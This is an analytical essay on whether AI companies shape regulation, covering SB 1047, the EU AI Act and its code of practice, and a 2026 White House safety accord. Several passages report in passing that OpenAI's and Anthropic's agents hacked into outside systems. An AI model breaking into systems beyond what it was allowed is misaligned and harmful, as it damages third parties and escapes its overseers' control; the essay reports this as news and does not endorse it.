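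A resignation is weaker evidence when outsiders don't know what the person gave up. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that the people building AI systems "earnestly believe" these systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put his own estimate of the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". Outsiders don't know what Coxon gave up, but Hubinger's reply is at least hard to explain as an attempt to reassure investors shortly before a share sale.

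After reporters revealed the exit terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore kept his, though he had not expected to when he refused the terms. The change was fairer to staff, but because former employees can now criticize OpenAI and keep their shares, their criticism is weaker evidence of what they would give up for their beliefs.

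## Whether interested parties get the text they ask for

Even if we knew why OpenAI or Anthropic asked for a rule, we wouldn't know whether asking made any difference. Legislators may have planned the rule already, or someone else may have persuaded them. To study whether requests influence a rule, researchers compare what people requested with successive drafts and the final text.

### What would establish capture

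The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that scholars have often found rules that match an industry's wishes but have rarely shown that the match was capture. The industry and the public may have wanted the same thing, or officials may have represented companies as they would anyone else affected by a rule.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a higher standard for claims of capture. Anyone making such a claim should state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused much of the move. For a single rule, this means finding a public-interest baseline, a request that someone can read and date, a later change in the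 text that matches the request, and no better explanation for the change.

Carpenter and Moss compare weaker evidence to suspecting a man of murdering his father because neighbors heard them argue a few days earlier. The argument is reason for the police to question him, but not enough to convict him. Stigler had recommended a similar inference, since he thought analysts should deduce a law's real purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost bound to succeed.

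In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while coming to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. The letter is good evidence of what Olney expected to gain, but even a written admission like this doesn't establish what the commission did.

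Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture because intent is hard to prove, but they think false diagnoses are more common. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, in which a rule does less good than it should but is still worth having. A developer that wins a concession may therefore have weakened a law without making it useless.

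Much of the evidence about AI companies does not meet this standard. Birhane and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as spreading the idea that regulation stifles innovation. These are useful records of what companies and governments did, but none could count as capture in Carpenter's sense without a matching change in a rule.

### What agencies do with comments

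Federal rulemaking is a good place to look for such changes because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when a larger share of the comments came from business.

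Earlier researchers had found little sign of such a bias, and influence seems to depend on who else is paying attention to a rule. Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited what interest groups could achieve.

Success also depends on the kind of request. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. A company that asks for ten definitions and gets six may therefore look more powerful than a campaign group that asks for one big change and gets nothing.

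Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) warns against measuring a commenter's influence by how often an agency mentions them. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

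The law gives agencies a reason to reply to comments at length. Levin (2025) describes how courts have long required agencies to respond to comments, a duty that the Supreme Court has more recently treated as part of the rulemaking procedure itself. An agency that ignores a detailed objection risks losing in court. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organized interests sent massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A long reply to a company's comment may therefore mean only that the agency expects the company to sue.

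Love's remaining third does not measure influence either. Some of those changes probably had other causes, so the figure overstates what the cited comments achieved, but it also leaves out whatever companies achieved before there was a proposal to comment on. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Yackee argues that interest groups often shape what goes into a proposed rule or keep an issue off the agenda. A company that gets what it wants at that stage has nothing left to ask for and may file a comment praising the proposal.

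Groups can also lobby near the end of rulemaking, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Part of the difference could be that businesses choose to lobby on rules that officials are already inclined to change.

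### Comments on AI rules

Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study is the closest equivalent for AI, though it covers what commenters supplied, not whether they got the text they asked for. The researchers started with 13,698 comments in 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, along with mass mailings and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test against comments marked by hand, the model found between 80 and 90 percent of the citations.

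A business comment of average length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. Of the 38 organizations that made 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

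Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let the AI industry capture regulators through superior information. I think this conclusion goes a little too far. A developer's most valuable information may be the result of an unpublished test on its own model. A comment can report that result without citing anything, so it would seem poor in evidence if judged by its number of sources.

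The study also cannot measure whether commenters got what they asked for. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. *Policy Influence*, a chapter by Devin Judge-Lord, shows how researchers could measure this once the rules exist. He grouped commenters into lobbying coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, coded by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI rules.

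### Channels that leave fewer records

Most influence on AI policy probably doesn't go through comments. In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues showed experts a list of possible channels and asked which were important. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Only one named information overload, in which companies bury officials in material. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the United States had hardly any rules for frontier AI at the time. They also show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how often it worked, and the list may have suggested some of the answers.

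Published requests can mislead. Drawing on interviews, Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone else in the room. If a staffer drops a provision after such a meeting, the final text won't show why it is missing.

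Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use safety work to argue against binding rules. They write that developers call their tests rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but call the science of testing too young for binding rules. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, and legislators wait. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire from spreading.

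But both claims can be true, because a test can be good enough for a company deciding whether to delay a release and still too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge don't say that the safety work is worthless, and they don't test whether the argument changed any law. In one of their examples, Anthropic commented on a California bill and argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because the science was immature. We can check what happened to that bill.

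### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans. The first draft would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office whose duties included reviewing developers' annual reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under that draft, the state's attorney general could have penalized a developer for breaking the rules even if no one had been hurt.

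On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It asked them to abolish the division and to rely mainly on penalties after a disaster. The committee passed a revised bill on August 15. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. OpenAI wrote in August that Congress should handle the subject instead of the states.

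| Request | Who made it | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic and other critics | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| No penalties before harm occurs | Anthropic and others in the industry | Agreed, except for imminent threats to public safety |
| Protect people who adapt open models | Open-source developers and start-ups | Exempted those spending under $10 million on the changes |
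| Open-source exceptions throughout the bill | AI Alliance | Refused |
| Leave the subject to Congress | OpenAI | Refused |

Anthropic's influence on the bill is unusually easy to trace. Its letter came before the amendments, and two of them closely match what it asked for. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*.

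The "many others" make it hard to give Anthropic all the credit. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) notes that the start-up investor Y Combinator and a host of AI start-ups had already attacked the bill. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball had warned that the division could lower the threshold for adapted models at will, extending its reach into schools or legal services. The appropriations committee might also have cut the new state office to save money, even if no one had written to it. Such committees have to consider what a bill will cost, and California was closing a deficit of more than $40 billion that year.

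Showing capture would also require a standard for what served the public interest, and people disagreed about that. Removing the division hurt the public if it would have caught dangerous models early, but helped if Ball was right about how it would grow. Anthropic clearly reduced its own legal risk, but it reduced the same risk for its competitors.

Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the Government Operations Agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors. This worried the company because it had objected to prescriptive rules. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

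The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier proposed adding the audits. Critics connected the audits with Dan Hendrycks, whose start-up might have won some of the work. To show that his stake influenced this part of the text, they would need evidence that he or his organization asked the committee for audits and that the committee would not have added them otherwise.

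In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments improved the bill but saw "substantial problems" with it. The Assembly still passed it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

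OpenAI got the result it wanted, but apparently not for the reason it gave. In his veto message, Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating these risks. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. Presumably few of the start-ups that fought the bill wanted a law that also covered small models. The industry had lobbied Newsom hard, and he may have had reasons he didn't write down, but the veto message is the only explanation he published.

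A study of whether interested parties get the text they ask for has to decide when to measure success, and the choice can reverse the result. A researcher who compared requests with the text in August would have counted Anthropic as a winner and OpenAI as a loser. A month later, OpenAI had what it wanted and Anthropic's amendments had no effect.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI mostly by how people used it. For example, a system for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to meet strict requirements. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. As these models improved, the European Parliament and the governments of the member states began to add such rules.

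In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though customers could use it in high-risk ways. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites this paper as an example of possible capture. The adopted Act does roughly what OpenAI asked on this point, because a model does not count as high-risk merely for being general-purpose. But the Commission had started from the same approach a year and a half before OpenAI's paper, so OpenAI may have helped defend the idea rather than introduce it.

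OpenAI did not escape regulation either, because the final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All makers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also write technical documentation. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

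Mistral's main request came later and went further. In the autumn of 2023, it argued that the Act should regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone. That November, France, Germany and Italy made a similar proposal, under which model makers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral. The request failed, because the deal negotiators reached that December gave model makers binding duties, backed by fines.

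Mistral still did fairly well out of the compromise. The models it had released by then had taken far less than 10²⁵ operations to train, which kept them out of the systemic-risk group. Mistral also benefited from the exemption for open-source models below that threshold, whose makers don't have to write the technical documentation. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry had tried to raise the compute threshold and widen the open-source exemption, so the adopted versions may be less generous than companies wanted.

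Yew and Judge's most direct claim about a text also concerns open source. In 2021 Google asked the Commission to make clear that open-source software was "out of scope", and Yew and Judge write that the final Act granted this exemption. The wording they quote is narrower, exempting open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans, or are subject to the rule that people must be told they are dealing with AI. Google therefore got an exemption only for the open-source systems that legislators were least worried about. Hugging Face, GitHub and several nonprofit groups had also campaigned for open-source developers.

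| Request | Who made it | What the Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | OpenAI | Agreed, but added separate duties for models |
| No binding duties on models | Mistral, with a similar proposal from France, Germany and Italy | Refused |
| Put open-source software out of scope | Google | Agreed in part |
| Summaries of training data | Authors, publishers and other rights holders | Agreed |

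The last row concerns copyright owners, who wanted to know whether developers had used their work so that they could demand payment or sue. Their financial interest in the Act was as clear as any developer's. Anyone who looked only for the influence of AI companies would have missed this request, which was one of the more successful in the chapter.

### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which gives developers an official way to show they are complying. Independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published the final version in July 2025.

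A draft from November 2024 listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The final code names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is no longer on the list, although civil rights groups wanted to keep it. Developers gained a shorter list, but some safety researchers also preferred to concentrate on catastrophes, so we can't tell from the change whose argument the experts accepted.

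Developers were less successful on outside testing. Google and Meta criticized the drafts in early 2025, and Google objected to compulsory testing by third parties. The final code still requires independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception might apply often, since there were few qualified evaluators in 2025.

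Days before the code came out, Mistral joined more than 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August as planned. Mistral signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These signatures are poor evidence that the companies got the text they wanted. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must find another way to prove that it does. Even a company that disliked much of the code may have signed because that was easier.

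### Bargaining, vetoes and rival interests

When several groups want the same thing, a company's success says little about its influence. Suppose that legislators adopt a certain kind of clause 50 percent of the time when only governments ask for it and 60 percent of the time when a company asks too. The share of the company's successes that it actually caused is:

(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 ≈ 0.17

In this invented example, crediting the company every time it asked for something and got it would be wrong in five cases out of six. Mistral had the support of three governments and Anthropic had the support of much of its industry, so their successes may well include many that would have happened even if they hadn't asked.

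Companies also choose their requests with bargaining in mind. One developer might ask for ten changes in the hope of getting five, while a more cautious one might ask for only the three it expects to get. If both are right, the cautious developer gets everything it asked for and the other gets half, even though the other changed more of the text. A company's letter is therefore an uncertain guide to what it wants, and its success rate is an even worse guide to its power.

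A veto can matter more than any amendment. Overriding Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was five votes short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. The governor's view therefore counted for more than those of most of the people who wrote the bill. Legislators who expect a veto may also weaken a bill in advance, without any company asking them to.

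Four or more countries can block an EU law if together they have more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent, so they needed only one ally to block the Act. But the Parliament also had to approve it, and wanted binding rules for models. Since either side could stop the law, we should expect a text between their positions, whatever Mistral had asked for.

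The negotiators were also settling other disputes, including when the police could use facial recognition. Governments wanted to give the police more freedom to use it, and the Parliament wanted to restrict it. The two sides may have traded concessions on facial recognition for concessions on AI models, much as South Carolina and Connecticut seem to have done over the slave trade and shipping laws. If so, a government's demands about policing might have shaped the final wording of a clause on AI models. The final talks took place behind closed doors, and no participant has published notes as detailed as Madison's.

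## Beard's method applied to the September 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch for the leaders of America's largest technology companies, and six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety with him. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, which makes it sound grander than it is. Still, it suits Beard's method better than most AI rules do, because it is short, we know who signed it, and reporters had identified who drafted it by the next day.

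### The terms

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the people who signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Reporters use two titles for the accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

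*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company is to set up internal controls, review its own risks, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditors' reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and the staff responsible should have enough power to act. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking into others, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had recently done.

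Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord sets no penalties and no timeline. The signatories wrote only that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

A stricter rule was under discussion but unlikely to pass soon. The Senate blocked a bill for mandatory reviews the same day. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that agreement in Congress was "elusive" and that the House's earlier AI proposals were already obsolete.

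### What the signatories own

Beard would have started with a list of property. The percentages here come from 2025 proxy statements, in which the companies report to shareholders what their directors and top executives own. The last column matters because the accord relies on company boards.

| Signatory | Main holding | Who controls the choice of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Founder's shares in Anthropic | A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of them |
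| Sundar Pichai | Well under 0.1 percent of Google's parent company | Its two founders, with just over half the votes |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 13 percent of Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60 percent of the votes |
| Greg Brockman | Founder's stake in OpenAI, a private company that files no proxy statement | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Jensen Huang | More than 3 percent of Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders |
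| Elon Musk | A controlling stake in SpaceX | Musk |
| Donald Trump | Millions of dollars in Nvidia shares | – |

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, leaked just before the lunch. Basu reports that it set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, each percent of the company would be worth $20 billion, and a co-founder with one percent who kept his pledge to give away 80 percent of his wealth would still have $4 billion. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion for each percent.

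The prospectus, like Nicholas Gilman's letter about the price of certificates, is also evidence of what an owner could foresee. In it, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws would apply. The company's leaders therefore knew before the lunch that legal rules could affect the value of their shares. The prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence of what they believe, because companies that sell shares list every risk their lawyers can identify, since investors may sue over one they left out.

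The six companies also have financial ties to one another. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings, and it has a stake in SpaceX. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and sells chips to the industry. If Google still owned a tenth of Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation, that stake would be worth $200 billion. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would "really be policing each other". But Google has less reason to expose a failure at a competitor it partly owns.

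A list of shares leaves out political donations. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A donation like this may help someone get a hearing. But Amodei, whom Trump's supporters had been attacking for weeks, attended the same lunch and signed the same document, so such a donation evidently wasn't required to take part.

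The property records show that all seven signatories had a stake in AI, ranging from a small fraction of one percent to control of a company. They don't explain why anyone signed. Pichai, a hired manager with a small share of his company, signed, and so did Zuckerberg, who can outvote all of his company's other shareholders combined.

### What the clauses do to those holdings

A clause may cost a company more than having no rule would, but less than a law would. The table gives the likely direction of the effect on a large developer that would lose from a compulsory law.

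| Clause | Compared with no rule | Compared with a compulsory law |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Small cost, unless staff can really delay a release | Gain, because the company decides which controls are "robust" |
| Internal risk reviews | Almost no cost | Small gain |
| Outside auditor | Modest fixed cost | Gain, because a bad report brings no fine |
| Board committee | Almost no cost | Gain, because directors read the reports instead of a regulator |
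| Possible later laws | Some risk | Depends on whether the accord delays a law or speeds one up |

The first clause has the widest range of possible costs. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, and such delays are expensive. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company could claim to follow the accord either by giving its safety staff the power to prevent this, which would be a real cost, or by giving them a new committee and no power, which would cost a few salaries.

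The board clause does very little to check Zuckerberg at Meta, because he has enough votes to replace directors who object to an alarming report. It could have more effect at Anthropic, where most of the directors need not depend on Amodei or the other shareholders for their seats.

Most of the financial benefit from the accord would come from preventing something worse. Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, and a compulsory law would reduce its value by 5 percent, or $100 billion. Suppose also that the accord costs $50 million a year, which investors treat as a loss of $1 billion in value. The company's gain in billions of dollars, if the accord lowers the probability of the law by *d*, is:

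100 × *d* − 1

The company breaks even on the accord if it makes the law one percentage point less likely. If it makes the law five points less likely, the company gains a net $4 billion, and someone who owns one percent of it gains $40 million. But senators could also use the line about later laws to tell their colleagues that the companies had already accepted audits in principle. If the accord made a law one point more likely, the company would lose $2 billion.

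These numbers are invented, and for some signatories even the direction may be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for compulsory rules that month. If they expected such rules to hurt their competitors more, an accord that reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate would cost them money. The same accord could therefore benefit Meta and hurt Anthropic, and nobody outside the companies knows what they estimated.

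Nvidia's expected gain is the easiest to work out. It makes most of its money from chips, so audits of frontier models would cost it little, while a law that slowed the development of those models could reduce its orders. Huang's reported effort to gather support for the accord fits both this interest and his stated view that companies earn trust through safety.

All six companies stood to benefit from an accord that calmed the public, regardless of what a law would do. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be good. Local opposition to data centers was growing, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Trump said the executives had also agreed to win over communities near data centers, for instance by supporting schools or reducing energy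 costs. This shared interest is probably the best financial explanation for why a chip maker, a search company and a closed developer signed the same text, though the evidence would look the same if they sincerely wanted to reassure the public.

The legal effects are harder to predict. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them could face claims that it misled its customers or investors. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rules on deceptive business practices. Audit reports could also affect lawsuits like the class action OpenAI was facing over the Hugging Face breach. A clean report from an outside auditor would help the company, but one describing a flaw it had failed to fix would help the plaintiffs.

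Beard could look up how the price of certificates changed, and a researcher today might try the same with shares. If Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent company rose more than the rest of the market when Trump posted the accord, investors presumably thought it good for them. But that day was a poor one for such a test, because OpenAI launched new products, the Times published its report, and investors were still reading Anthropic's prospectus. With this much other news and only three of the six companies' shares to examine, the result would mean almost nothing.

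### Comparison with people who had less at stake

The next step is to find people who resemble the signatories but lack their holdings. News reports provide a few candidates, who disagree with one another.

Rugaber and colleagues interviewed two academics at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan, an engineer, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

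Pascal pointed out a real limit of self-interest. Trump argued that the companies would behave because their own survival was at stake, which is partly right. A founder with $20 billion in one company has a strong reason to prevent an accident that would destroy it. But if an accident did $5 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a $2 trillion company could lose at most $2 trillion. Other people would bear the remaining $3 trillion, and the founder's shares give him no reason to worry about that loss.

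Three academics, however, are a very poor comparison group. Reporters chose them, perhaps expecting them to have doubts, and didn't say who funds the academics' research. None of the three would have to pay for an audit, but even if they had no financial interest at all, they differ from Zuckerberg in many other ways.

Londono (2026) took a friendlier view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He works at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, so one could predict this view from his politics without knowing what shares he owns. Approval from people without a large stake in a developer weakens the claim that only money could explain the accord.

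The better comparison is with Microsoft and Amazon, which had a great deal at stake but didn't sign the accord, even though Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos both came to the lunch. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Two of the largest investors in frontier AI ended up on the other side from the developers they had invested in, which is the kind of split Beard thought would disprove his theory.

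This is less damaging than it sounds, because a company can stay off a list if it dislikes the terms, doesn't consider itself a frontier developer, or has lawyers who want more than a few days with the text. Microsoft probably doesn't object to voluntary pledges in general, since it later signed a British one. A researcher could learn more from a candid account of why Microsoft held back than from searching the signatories' portfolios further.

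### What six signatures reveal

Six competitors with different holdings signed the same text, which leaves no difference in their positions for their holdings to explain. Regressions on the Philadelphia votes have the same problem wherever the delegates agreed. A unanimous vote for a strict rule would at least be surprising, but the accord's terms were so undemanding that nearly any company could have signed it, whatever its leaders wanted.

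Refusing would also have been awkward. Anthropic had already received weeks of bad publicity for staying off the open-weights letter in July, and this time the president was in the room. Suppose a leader who cared only about money would sign 95 percent of the time, and one who cared mainly about safety would sign 90 percent of the time. If we start out thinking the two types equally likely, the signature raises the probability that money was the motive from 50 percent to:

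0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The signatories' later remarks are slightly more informative. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Amodei used the same words, added that the technology had "very real risks", and said that how to deal with them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and gave Trump the credit. These remarks match what each man had already been saying for months. Under the accord's wording, Amodei could have signed in the hope that voluntary audits would lead to compulsory ones, and Zuckerberg in the hope that they wouldn't.

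### Who drafted it

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea was Zuckerberg's. Stan summarizes her account and Politico's. Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before the lunch, and the idea came out of their conversation. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

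This is fairly good evidence. Gold had three sources and Politico had five, although all were anonymous and some may have been the same people. Somebody close to Zuckerberg might have wanted to exaggerate his part in a popular announcement. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg said publicly that the leaders had drafted the principles together, which is compatible with one of them writing the first version.

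Zuckerberg, whose company would have to follow the rules, wrote the first draft of them with help from a chip maker and the government. This links a holding to a text more strongly than Beard could for most of the framers, but it doesn't establish that Zuckerberg wrote the draft to protect his shares.

Meta's record suggests that Zuckerberg wanted to avoid fines. In 2025 the company refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, which also called for outside evaluation but was backed by a law and fines. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg was circulating a text with outside audits and no fines. He may have objected to penalties all along. He may also have become more worried about safety after the summer's hacking incidents, or have objected to something else in the European code, such as its copyright chapter.

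Zuckerberg is also probably not the reason the accord has no penalties. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. His administration would probably have rejected a draft with fines, whoever had written it. Without Zuckerberg's page, there would most likely have been no page at all, in which case his effect was to add a few weak commitments. Carpenter's standard for capture requires policy to shift away from the public interest, and there was no earlier federal text for Zuckerberg to weaken. A case for capture would have to show that the accord prevented a better law, with evidence that senators who might have supported such a law changed their minds because of the accord.

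To trace interests in the wording, a researcher would need Zuckerberg's first draft and the changes that Huang and the officials made to it. If Zuckerberg's draft included the sentence about later laws, that would count against the idea that he wanted only to prevent legislation. If officials or Amodei asked for the sentence, it would count as a concession.

In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed a British pledge of ten principles for developing AI responsibly, after two months of talks that began with an invitation from King Charles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and America, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Four of the companies that signed the White House accord also signed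 this text, which no AI company had drafted, so they evidently don't need to write a voluntary promise themselves before they will sign it. Comparing the two documents clause by clause would be an easy way to see what difference an industry drafter makes, although the foundation had to write something that the companies would accept.

### After the signing

At the White House, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by his new AI czar, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three must disclose their assets publicly.

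The auditors also have an interest in the accord. By November the accounting firm EY was advising company directors on it in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which recommends more active oversight by boards. That may be good advice, and it is also what we would expect from a firm that sells audits.

An outside auditor may have a stronger reason than a director to please a developer. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report ended the contract, the auditor would lose up to $50 million in revenue, while the accord sets no fine for an auditor that is too lenient. The size of the fee and who can dismiss the auditor will affect how independent the audits are, but neither would appear in a list of what the seven signatories own.
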